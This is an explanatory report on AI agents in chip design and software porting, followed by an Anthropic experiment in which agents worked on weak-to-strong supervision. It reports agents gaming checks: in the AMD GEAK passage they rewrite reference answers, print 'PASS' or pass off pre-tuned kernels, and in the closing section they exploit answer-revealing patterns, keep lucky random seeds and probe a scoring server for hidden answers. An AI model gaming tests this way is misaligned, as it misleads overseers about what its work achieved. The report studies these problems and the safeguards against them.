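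AMD also claims that ROCm.AI makes models run 3.3 times as fast on average as the previous version of its software, and train 2.4 times as fast. Each average covers three models that AMD tested in its own laboratory. The figures do not isolate what agents contributed. According to AMD's notes on the 3.3 figure, the faster setup also used a newer release of the serving program for one model and a different serving program for another, so some of the gain may come from ordinary software updates.

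Shan and colleagues looked at the code behind these tools and found that much of the engineering went into preventing agents from cheating. AMD's kernel-writing agent, GEAK, has a mode that discards any changes the agent makes to the test files, since it could otherwise pass by rewriting the reference answer. Another program checks for code that just prints "PASS". A third safeguard bans certain ready-made libraries, so that an agent can't call a kernel that AMD's engineers have already tuned and present its speed as the agent's own work. At one point GEAK was scoring the old kernel instead of the agent's new one. With such problems fixed, GEAK's records include a speedup of about 22% for a complete model on the MI355X, but only about 10% for one type of kernel.

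The most useful evidence from outside the chip makers and AI companies comes from engineers at SemiAnalysis, who test how fast new models run on different chips. They have an agent fetch the published settings for a model, write the connecting code, start the tests and watch for errors. When something breaks, the agent looks for the cause and either tries again or asks a person. The team has contributed several of the fixes to vLLM and other public projects, where anyone can inspect them. The team says that two and a half engineers could not have worked at this pace three to six months earlier. The engineers delegate this work but still guide and review the fixes. Because the work recurs with every new model, it is better evidence of a trend than a single weekend's work.

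### Too few machines to test on

An agent that writes kernels needs chips to run them on. AMD does not have enough, and most of the AMD engineers whom Shan and colleagues heard from complained about a lack of stable GPU clusters for developing and testing software. An engineer working on models spread over several servers used to need a couple of servers. Now one engineer may have dozens of agents running at once, each with code to test. If 20 agents each need two eight-GPU servers, the engineer's demand rises from 16 GPUs to 320.

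AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X chips for its developers in July and planned to add another 6,000 later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimate that even with these additions, AMD's developers would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's have. AMD's management had also taken machines away from the team that maintains vLLM on its chips. That team had aimed to have 90% as many mandatory tests as Nvidia's version by the July event, but the share fell instead. The new MI455X worsens the shortage because engineers have to test software on it as well as on the MI355X.

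Anthropic's engineer could give Claude a whole rack for a weekend. At a company with more agents than machines, agents would have to wait, and engineers would have to decide which experiments to run. Hardware is thus what economists call a weak link, because better agents cannot make up for a lack of chips to test on. The limit isn't permanent, since AMD can buy or build more machines, and good simulators would reduce the need for them. This limit didn't apply to NVCell, because its rule checker is a program and needs no manufactured chip.

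AMD is nevertheless applying agents more widely. Its chief technology officer sets a goal of a tenfold gain in engineering productivity "over time" in *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* (2026). The article's one example from chip design is a problem that engineers had investigated for weeks and agents resolved in a day. The article also says that some processes do not suit agents yet, particularly where data is scattered or nobody has written down how the work is done, but neither problem applies to a cell library or a serving program.

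### A port in thirty minutes

Early in 2026, a Reddit user called johnnytshi reported using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to port an entire CUDA backend to AMD's ROCm in half an hour. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and a backend is the part of a program that runs on a particular kind of hardware. The only difficulty johnnytshi reported was that the two versions arranged data in memory differently. Some people saw the port as the end of the "CUDA moat", the advantage Nvidia has because so much software works only on its chips.

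Zuhair was more doubtful in *The "Famous" Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA's CUDA Backend to ROCm*. The user had not named the program, and ROCm imitates much of CUDA, so a simple port mostly involves replacing commands with very similar ones. Large programs with many connected parts would be harder to port. Zuhair also doubted that Claude Code could tune kernels closely to a chip's memory caches, the source of much of their speed.

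The program may have been Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. johnnytshi's *feat: Add ROCm backend with attention network support* proposes adding such a backend to it. GitHub, where the project is hosted, lists the proposal as closed, which normally means the maintainers did not merge it. If this is the same port, the thirty minutes produced code that the author considered complete but the project did not adopt in that form. The story shows that a hobbyist could get a first version very quickly in early 2026. It is poor evidence about finished ports, which also have to be fast, correct and maintained.

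### A specialised program and a general agent

Nvidia's researchers have worked on NVCell since at least 2021, and it does only one job. They chose how to represent a cell, which moves the program could make and what to reward, and none of those choices would help anyone port a serving program. Claude received one instruction from one engineer, and the same model also writes chip software and runs alignment experiments. If a general agent does such jobs reliably, a company can give it the next one without first spending years on a specialised program. Automation would then spread much faster than it did with tools like NVCell.

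The evidence for NVCell is better. Nvidia has published its method and success rates, including the failures, and has kept developing NVCell as manufacturing processes changed. NVCell shows that a company can automate almost all of a skilled job when the job is narrow and a program can check every result. But Nvidia had achieved most of the saving by 2021, before language-model agents could do much engineering, so the overnight port is not evidence of a shift in 2026.

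The AMD weekend is weak evidence of a recent shift. A general agent apparently did in days what Anthropic had expected to be a large project, and both Tillet and SemiAnalysis's engineers report that agents became much better at this kind of work within about half a year. The success rate is unknown. Anthropic plans to install its first gigawatt of Helios racks in the first half of 2027, and its engineers will have to port much of the low-level software again because the racks' MI455X chips have a different instruction set. If they publish the hours people spent, the attempts that failed and the final speed compared with Nvidia's chips, readers will be able to tell whether the weekend was typical.

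## Case reports: AI in the design of whole chips

Designing a whole chip involves many more stages than porting software or circuits, and there is usually no working version to compare the result against. Verkor, a start-up, reports that its agents took several designs from a written brief to a finished layout. OpenAI says its models sped up development of its first chip, and the two largest makers of chip design software, Synopsys and Cadence, now advertise "autonomous" AI engineers.

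### A processor from 219 words

Verkor's system, Design Conductor, runs many sessions of language models from leading companies. The sessions share a memory, edit files, operate design tools and hand tasks to one another. In December 2025 Verkor gave the system a 219-word description of a small processor. Within twelve hours it had laid out several versions, the fastest with a clock rate of 1.48 GHz, according to the paper *Design Conductor*. The processor, called VerCore, scored 3261 on CoreMark, a standard test of processor speed. Verkor considers that score roughly equal to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011.

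The description was short but specified much of the architecture. VerCore had to follow RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute, and use "a simple 5-stage pipelined design". Each instruction in such a design passes through five stages, so the processor can work on five instructions at once. Other lines were "DO NOT support compressed instructions", "Aim for a clock rate of 1.6 GHz" and "You need to achieve a CPI <= 1.5", where CPI is the average number of clock cycles per instruction. The description also specified which layout software to use and when in each cycle the input signals would arrive.

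The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing example instructions through the pipeline, cycle by cycle. It then wrote the RTL one module at a time, each with its own testbench, and fixed each module until it passed. To test the whole processor, it ran programs on the simulated circuit and on Spike, an existing program that simulates a RISC-V processor, and compared the results. In one test the circuit stored a wrong value. The agent converted the record of the circuit's signals into a table, searched it with a short script and found the cause. After a jump, the processor had executed an instruction that it had already fetched but should have discarded.

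Once the tests passed, the agent worked on speed. A chip's clock can run only as fast as its slowest path allows, so the agent read the layout tools' timing reports and rewrote the RTL along the slow paths. It also tried different ways of handling branches, the points where a program may jump elsewhere, and produced a layout for each before choosing. This was practical because VerCore is only about 70 micrometres on a side.

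Verkor reports that the models sometimes read RTL as if its lines ran one after another, as they do in ordinary software, and once assumed that fewer lines would mean a faster circuit. After missing a timing target, the agent began a major redesign of the pipeline before looking for a simpler explanation. The timing reports eventually exposed such errors, but the unnecessary work used extra computing. Verkor concluded that experienced architects still need to guide the system.

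The job was much more like a port than it first appears, because Spike gave the agent the correct result for every instruction. Teams designing an unusual chip often have to write such a reference themselves.

The twelve-hour figure also excludes some of the human work. Verkor found that without the CPI requirement, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much less efficiently. Verkor must have learned this from other runs, but it has not published how many there were or how long people spent improving the description.

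Verkor is too generous in describing the layouts as ready for tape-out. They follow ASAP7, a set of 7-nanometre design rules that Arizona State University and Arm created for teaching and research. No factory manufactures chips to those rules, so Verkor would have to redo the layout for a real process. The clock rate also fell 7.5% short of the target. The paper's title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the paper names only two test programs, CoreMark and MD5, a small program that computes checksums. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* pointed out that VerCore had not been made as a physical chip.

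### An accelerator from a research paper

Some engineers objected that the models may have seen open RISC-V processors in their training data, so the agent may have been partly recalling a design. Krishna and colleagues dismiss this as "a specious point" in a footnote, but their second system is a better answer. In May 2026 they reported that Design Conductor 2.0, using models released in April, had designed VerTQ, an accelerator that implements Google's TurboQuant compression method. They knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, so recall alone is unlikely to explain the design, although many of its parts, such as the floating-point units, have published precedents.

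AI agents took 80 hours to design VerTQ, which implements a compression method called TurboQuant in hardware. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. TurboQuant shrinks this cache by a factor of 4.3. VerTQ does the compression and also calculates how much weight the model should give each earlier token, without decompressing the data first. The design contains 5,129 arithmetic units and, according to the layout tools, runs at 125 MHz on a large FPGA.

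People left more of the architecture open this time. They told the agents to "consider how we should structure VerTQ and set its interfaces", though they also suggested a block that sits in front of the memory. They made the job easier by adding that "we don't care about handling any error conditions", which many commercial products must handle. The agents also received the TurboQuant paper and a working software version.

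The software version was a less exact reference than Spike. VerTQ uses less precise numbers in some places, so its results differed slightly from the software's even where the circuit was correct. The agents had to trace each difference to find out whether it came from rounding or a bug. Most were harmless, but one exposed a fault in the unit that calculates exponentials, and the agents replaced the unit's formula with a more accurate one.

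The largest gap in the testing concerns text length. Verkor had few servers for simulation, so the agents could test VerTQ with a complete language model only on a context of 64 tokens, or about 50 words. The design is meant to save memory, which matters most for long texts. Some faults appear only when small errors accumulate or the cache fills up, and a test on 64 tokens could easily miss them. Krishna and colleagues say that a server farm or an emulator could allow tests on 32,000 tokens. They report no measurements from a physical FPGA and no manufactured version of VerTQ.

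They also describe three smaller designs. The running times below are calculated from the ratios they give.

| Design | What people supplied | What the agents checked it against | Running time | Computing cost (VerCore = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 219-word description | Spike | 12 hours | 1 |
| Floating-point adder | A few lines, then a new device and a higher speed target | A standard numerical library | About 9 hours | 2.1 |
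| New feature for a network switch | An existing switch design and a detailed specification | Simulations of about 23,000 data packets | About 4 hours | 0.8 |
| Encryption core | A short brief, then a second target technology | A standard encryption library | About 48 hours | 4 |
| VerTQ | About a page of instructions, the paper and the software version | The software version | 80 hours | 12 |

The switch feature cost the least, probably because a person had already done much of the design, including deciding when each counter should reset. The adder is very small but cost twice as much as VerCore, because the agents spent most of their effort on 918,000 test cases. Verification and timing used the most computing across the designs, and they also take the most labour in human teams.

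Krishna and colleagues chose these four designs from "many design tasks" and do not say how the others turned out, so readers can't calculate a success rate. They report that human review was the main bottleneck, but not how many hours it took. The only remedy they found was for designers to think through the main constraints beforehand.

Verkor expects systems like this, which it sells, to let teams tape out the most complex chips in three to six months. Tom's Hardware notes that computing needs grow disproportionately as designs become more complex. But VerTQ cost only 12 times as much as VerCore, while Krishna and colleagues say the new system can handle tasks 80 times as large. Better models may account for the difference. According to a LessWrong post, *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*, Verkor says it is working with several of the ten largest fabless companies,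 which design chips but leave manufacturing to others. A tape-out by one of those companies would be far stronger evidence than another layout.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, has been fabricated, but it is unclear how much of it AI designed. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, an experienced maker of custom chips, to run models that have already been trained (inference). The companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI (2026) believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance custom chip. OpenAI says its models helped "accelerate parts of the design and optimization process".

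The length of the project depends on when you start counting. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's talk at a chip conference, gives nine months from the first RTL to tape-out. It dates the architectural concept to late 2024, about a year before tape-out. A custom chip typically takes one and a half to two years to design from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Jalapeño was faster than that by any of these counts, but the saving could be anything from a couple of months to more than a year.

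According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the models helped the team explore possible circuits and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. They also improved the arithmetic circuits. At the conference OpenAI reported a 10% smaller matrix unit, the part that multiplies large tables of numbers, and a 56% gain over a human baseline on one type of multiplier. Shan and colleagues also report an 8% reduction in the area of another type of arithmetic unit, but note that OpenAI did not specify the operating conditions for its comparisons. These gains are useful, but they do not show that the chip reached tape-out earlier.

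Several things besides AI could explain the speed. Broadcom turned the design into manufacturable silicon, and Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one custom chip to the next. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI "did the core design" while Broadcom contributed specific knowledge. The chip doesn't have to train models or run older software, so the architects could leave out a good deal. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. The tape-out date alone doesn't show how much time AI saved and how much Broadcom's reuse of logic saved. Separating the two would require the schedules of similar Broadcom projects that didn't use OpenAI's models, or a record of the hours spent on each stage.

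The project also provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, a month before Verkor's first run, and OpenAI says earlier generations of its models helped design the chip.

Evidence about the software is better, because OpenAI compared AI with human experts on the same job. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions. If those parts take up half the running time, speeding them up 1.65 times would make the whole model about 25% faster. OpenAI also brought three open-weight models to high performance on Jalapeño within two months. People were closely involved in the early kernel work, but Shan and colleagues report that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, later wrote kernels for DeepSeek's attention method without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.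 OpenAI's simulator of the chip is accurate to within 5%, which should let agents test many ideas without occupying scarce hardware.

### What the benchmarks found

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis. On the three open-weight models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as quickly. The tests were only partly independent, because OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full set of tests. They confirmed that the models scored as well on school mathematics on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips, which makes it less likely that Jalapeño's speed comes from calculation errors.

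Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than the best public results for Rubin, but about the same output per dollar. Rubin's results benefited from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, while Jalapeño's did not. However, the tests used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000. Long sessions with agents put more strain on the software, and Shan and colleagues had seen no results for them.

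In August OpenAI had only engineering samples, and a revised version was already being manufactured. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reported that OpenAI expected to install a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the software's immaturity a weak point. The benchmarks are good evidence that OpenAI and Broadcom designed a competitive chip quickly, but they cannot show how much AI contributed.

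### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google published much more about its own use of AI in chip design, yet researchers have argued about it for years. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described the system now called AlphaChip in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*. AlphaChip does only part of the floorplanning. It positions macros, which are large blocks such as memories. The agent places them on a grid one at a time, and a conventional program then arranges the small cells around them. The agent's score depends on estimated wire length and how crowded the layout is. Training on earlier chip blocks is supposed to make it better at new ones.

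Google researchers reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce floorplans that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area, a task that could take experts months. Google also used AlphaChip on the next generation of its AI chip, the TPU.

The first serious challenge came from inside Google, where Satrajit Chatterjee and colleagues compared the method with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, along with some that make it worse. They found that annealing did better. The New York Times reported in May 2022 that Google had declined to publish their paper and had dismissed Chatterjee that March.

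A group at the University of California, San Diego, then tried to reproduce the method, using some code Google had released and rebuilding missing parts. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reported that simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence generally did better than Google's method on their test circuits. They also found that the method benefited from starting positions supplied by a commercial design tool. Kahng later retracted the favourable commentary he had written for Nature when the original paper appeared. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, argued in Communications of the ACM in 2024 that the Nature paper left out details needed to check its claims.

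Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped some training runs too soon. They also pointed out that Markov worked for a company that sells competing tools. The objection about earlier chips is strong, because learning from them was the main idea of the method. But the group could not have repeated Google's training, which used confidential TPU blocks. Google did not release a version already trained on those blocks until 2024.

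Nature reviewed the paper again and published an addendum in 2024 instead of retracting it. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of TPU, and the chip company MediaTek has built on the method. The critics have not withdrawn their objections. Google's repeated use is good evidence that its engineers find AlphaChip useful, but outsiders can't tell whether it beats ordinary tools because they can't run both on the confidential TPU blocks. OpenAI has not published enough for anyone to attempt even the San Diego group's test on Jalapeño's circuits.

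### The autonomous engineers on sale

Synopsys and Cadence can test their agents on many customers' designs, so they are better placed than OpenAI or Verkor to show a trend. Their products are mostly for verification and layout. The verification agent that Synopsys (2026) demonstrated in July splits up a verification goal, writes a test plan, runs the tests, traces failures and continues until the tests have exercised enough of the design. Synopsys reports 20% more coverage and a speedup of up to fifty times with this agent. A footnote describes the baseline as "traditional verification workflows" without Synopsys's agents, but does not identify the design or the team, or give the number of trials. Customers were still evaluating the product.

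The next day, Synopsys (2026) reported a smaller gain from a debugging workflow it developed with Microsoft. It said the workflow shortened the debugging cycle by 25–40% in early evaluations. That makes debugging 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. The two figures cover different work, so they don't contradict each other, but a customer planning a project would do better to rely on the smaller one. AMD was evaluating these workflows for its next products and gave no results of its own.

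Cadence's equivalent is the ChipStack AI Super Agent, launched in February. Altera, a customer that makes FPGAs, said it had cut verification effort about tenfold "in some areas", according to I-Connect007's *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design*. Altera described a system with an engineer in the loop and did not say how much of its verification those areas cover. If those areas made up a fifth of the verification work, total effort would fall by 18%. At the launch, a Cadence executive called fully autonomous chip design a "moonshot" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

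By the Computex trade show a few months later, Cadence was describing ChipStack as fully autonomous. It said Nvidia's engineers would use it to validate RTL more than 40 times as fast, according to I-Connect007. The announcement describes what engineers "will" do, so the figure is better read as a target than as a record of finished projects. Nvidia says it is the first customer and already uses ChipStack to verify its chips. Nvidia is also a supplier, since ChipStack uses its models and security software. It provides a common platform for the agents of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, according to Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*.

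In the autumn, Synopsys introduced Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents, and planned to make it generally available by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Two days later it announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model that is supposed to operate chip design tools itself (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). In October, Cadence announced Maestro, a set of models tuned for its agents. Cadence claims results up to 30% better than a general-purpose model's (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models built to run specialized chip design*). Only selected customers were due to get early access in 2026.

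Downing (2026) observes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the vendors mean different things by "autonomous", but that all their agents still depend on older design tools. This dependence is a safeguard because a conventional simulator or rule checker can reject a faulty circuit however confident the agent is, but it does not protect against a misread specification.

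## Experiment: agents and the problem of weak supervision

In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic used the same score to measure nine agents and two human researchers on an alignment problem. The agents' best result was about four times as high as the humans'. The significance of that gap depends on what the score measures and how fair the comparison was.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

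AI companies shape their models largely by having people rate the models' answers and training the models to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider what happens when they can't. For example, a future model might write a million lines of code so complicated that nobody can tell whether it is safe to run.

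Burns and colleagues at OpenAI devised weak-to-strong supervision, the substitute problem that Anthropic's researchers later adopted. A small, weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and a larger, stronger one for the future system. The weak model labels a set of examples, for instance by marking which of two answers is better. The strong model then trains on those labels, including the wrong ones.

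The strong model may avoid simply copying its teacher's mistakes because it has already learned a great deal from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It may already be able to recognise the better answer and need the labels only to learn what the task is. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this explanation with tests on hundreds of saved versions of language models. Students began to surpass their teachers only after enough pre-training, and the change was fairly abrupt.

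### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's score on a test, "student" is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels instead.

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% has recovered 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97. A student that falls to 58% has a PGR of −0.1. The research group EleutherAI notes that a student that imitates its teacher exactly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

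In the original experiments, a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 a range of language tasks. Plain training on the teacher's labels typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions. The results were much worse on predicting which chat answers people would prefer, the task Anthropic later gave its agents.

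The outlook for very capable models is less encouraging. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), a paper on image recognition, found that PGR fell steadily as the teacher became weaker relative to the student. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its mathematical model, a student trained on weak labels won't converge on the right answers however many labels it gets, even if the strong model tries to correct the labels first.

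Burns and colleagues acknowledge two ways in which the substitute is easier than the real problem. First, a future system will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may learn to imitate human errors more readily than today's students imitate a small model's errors. Second, today's strong models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the test tasks well, and no comparable text will exist for tasks that are beyond people. A high PGR is therefore good evidence that a method works on the substitute, but only indirect evidence that it would help people supervise a more capable system.

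### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen and colleagues used two small public models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a student with 4 billion. They built three datasets in which the model chooses between two options. In the chat dataset, it picks the answer that people preferred. In the other two, it judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem, or a piece of code, is correct. Each dataset has one set of test questions similar to the training questions and another that is harder or comes from a different source.

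The two human researchers, who also co-wrote the study, spent their seven days working on four earlier methods. The first trains the strong model on all the teacher's labels, and the second only on labels the teacher was confident about. The third is meant to draw out the strong model's judgement without any labels. The fourth trains the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher decide. The best of these methods reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat dataset.

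Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same dataset. Each could write code and train models in its own sandbox, an isolated workspace. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. A separate server held the correct answers and returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted predictions. Wen and colleagues gave the agents no fixed procedure. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. Computing and Claude usage cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

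### One of the agents' methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, which achieved PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. Some are very simple. One trains the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then more cautiously on all of them, and achieved a PGR of 0.68.

A more elaborate method, called EM Posterior, reached 0.78. It estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly:

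1. Before any training, the strong model compares the two answers in each example. It does so several times, with different wordings and with the answers in both orders, and the program records how strongly it leans towards one of them.
2. The program notes how confident the teacher was, how steady the strong model's preference was, and whether the two models agreed.
3. From these clues it estimates how often the teacher errs on examples of each kind. It has no correct answers to consult, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
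4. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference, giving the label less weight where the teacher seems unreliable.
5. The student trains on the combined labels. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and the program goes through the correction and training once more.

Suppose the strong model assigns a 70% probability to answer A being better, but the teacher chose B. If the teacher is wrong 40% of the time on such examples, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of about 61%, so the program chooses A instead. If the teacher is wrong only 10% of the time, A's probability drops to about 21% and the program keeps the teacher's choice.

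Statisticians have long used this kind of reasoning to deal with unreliable labels. The agent's contribution was to combine existing ideas into a method that worked for this problem. Wen and colleagues describe most of the methods as intuitive, but call a few "alien", meaning people would have been unlikely to think of them. Their example is Overlap Density, which selects the examples whose labels best match how the strong model groups them.

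The example is weak evidence that agents find ideas people would miss. Shin, Cooper and Sala had already introduced overlap density in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024). They argued that a student learns most from examples that contain both an easy pattern, which lets the teacher label them correctly, and a hard pattern that only the student can pick up. The agent's program calculates different quantities, but it shares the name and the general idea of selecting data that lets a student outperform its teacher. The paper may well have been in Claude's training data. The method could still be useful even if it isn't original.

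Another worry was that the agents would raise the score by adding tricks until the method worked only on this dataset. Wen and colleagues tracked the programs' length and had Claude rate their complexity. Both rose at first, but later the PGR kept rising while the programs' complexity stayed about the same.

### The effect of different starting directions

Humans gave each agent on the team that reached 0.97 a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (techniques for examining what goes on inside a model) or giving some training examples more weight than others. These directions were short and deliberately vague. Clark quotes one in full in *Import AI 454*: "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation".

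Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without hints. These agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made slower progress, and Anthropic reports that their final PGR was almost three times the human result, or somewhat below 0.69. The hints therefore seem to have added about 0.3 to the PGR, though luck may account for part of the difference because only one team worked under each condition. The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found no link between the breadth of the agents' ideas and their scores.

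More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had made them follow a fixed sequence of proposing ideas, planning, coding and testing. The agents did worse than when they could decide for themselves, because the sequence pushed them into full training runs before they had checked whether an idea was plausible. Without it, they tended to run a small experiment first. Giving them a large pool of specific ideas in advance also made their results much worse.

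Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, regards suggesting directions as the only meaningful role people played in the research, but this leaves out most of the human work. People chose the problem and the measure, found a suitable pair of models, built three datasets, removed patterns that gave answers away and wrote the software the agents used. They also ran many development trials to learn how the agents worked best. The $18,000 does not include any of this labour.

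### How even was the match?

If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the task, about a seventh of the agents' 800. But agent-hours are much cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers in their own study $150 an hour. At that rate, 112 hours would cost $16,800 before any computing, close to what the agents cost in total. A laboratory deciding how to spend its budget would care more about the cost than the hours.

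A more serious imbalance is that the researchers tuned methods that others had published, while the agents could invent their own. The human PGR of 0.23 shows how well four existing methods work after competent people tune them for a week. The two researchers might have done much better if they had spent that week looking for a better method. They were also testing a system they had helped build, so they had little incentive to maximize the human score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, aptly describe the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison".

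The agents also received working code for the human methods, so they did not have to reproduce earlier research. This is a smaller advantage, since the researchers had published methods to start from too. But the agents started their 800 hours from the point the researchers had reached after a week of work.

Finally, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They never saw the test answers, but they could learn something about the test from each PGR, and an agent that keeps whatever scores best is selecting partly for luck. Wen and colleagues concede that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used while developing a method. Burns and colleagues had also checked their scores many times, but they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks until the end.

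When an agent repeatedly scores its program on the same data, the program can end up performing much worse on other data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents that wrote programs to process recordings of Quran recitation. In one run, the agent's program had an error score of 0.045 on the data used for tuning but 0.588 on data the agent could not test against. In four other runs, the gap was only 0.04 to 0.08.

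Luck alone is unlikely to explain the result on the chat dataset. Suppose chance typically moves a method's PGR by 0.03 in either direction. The best of 100 equally good attempts would then look about 0.075 better than it is, a tenth of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. The 0.97 is probably too high, but the agents almost certainly found much better methods than the four they started with. Wen and colleagues tested in two ways whether those methods are useful elsewhere.

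### Other datasets and a larger model

The researchers first applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat dataset to mathematics and code. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not to add or remove any part of a method. This is a good safeguard because a method that an agent devised for chat answers can't contain a trick for the mathematics questions.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
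|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Their second-best method | Not stated | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method worked on both new datasets. On code it recovered less than half of the gap, but this was still twice the human result. The second method reduced performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies on the strong model's judgement before training, and that this 4-billion-parameter model is much worse at judging code than mathematics.

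The second test was closer to real use. Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4.0, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The task was again to predict which chat answers people find more helpful. The best version scored 0.5 points higher on the final test, a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues' more detailed account identifies it as EM Posterior, which had reached only 0.78 on the small models. If they are right, Anthropic has not reported testing the 0.97 method on a commercial model.

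Wen and colleagues blame the failure on the first step of EM Posterior. Sonnet 4.0 had to choose between two answers with a single letter, A or B, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. If the strong model assigns both answers equal probability, Bayes' rule returns the teacher's label, and the student learns what it would have learned without the method. Wen and colleagues suspect that Sonnet could have given clearer preferences if it had reasoned before answering, but they didn't try this.

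The explanation is plausible, and it reveals a weakness of the approach. Agents exploit whatever works for the models and data they are given, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. They can try hundreds of variations on small models because each training run is short, but the large models that companies want to improve may respond differently. Some ideas that failed on the 4-billion-parameter student, such as those using reinforcement learning, might work on a stronger one, but an agent that experiments only on small models will discard them.

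A single trial of one method, which was probably not the best one, is too little evidence to say that the results "vanished in production", as the technology news site The Decoder did in its headline. But the burden of proof lies with those who expect the methods to be useful in practice, and so far they have no positive result on a commercial model.

### Gaming the score

Some agents engaged in reward hacking. On mathematics and code, they found patterns in the data that revealed the right answers without help from the teacher, so Wen and colleagues used only the chat dataset for the main contest. Agents also repeated training runs with different random starting points and built on the luckiest one. Some used the scoring server to work out a few hidden answers.

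When the researchers blocked one of these tricks, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any looser, more practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks.

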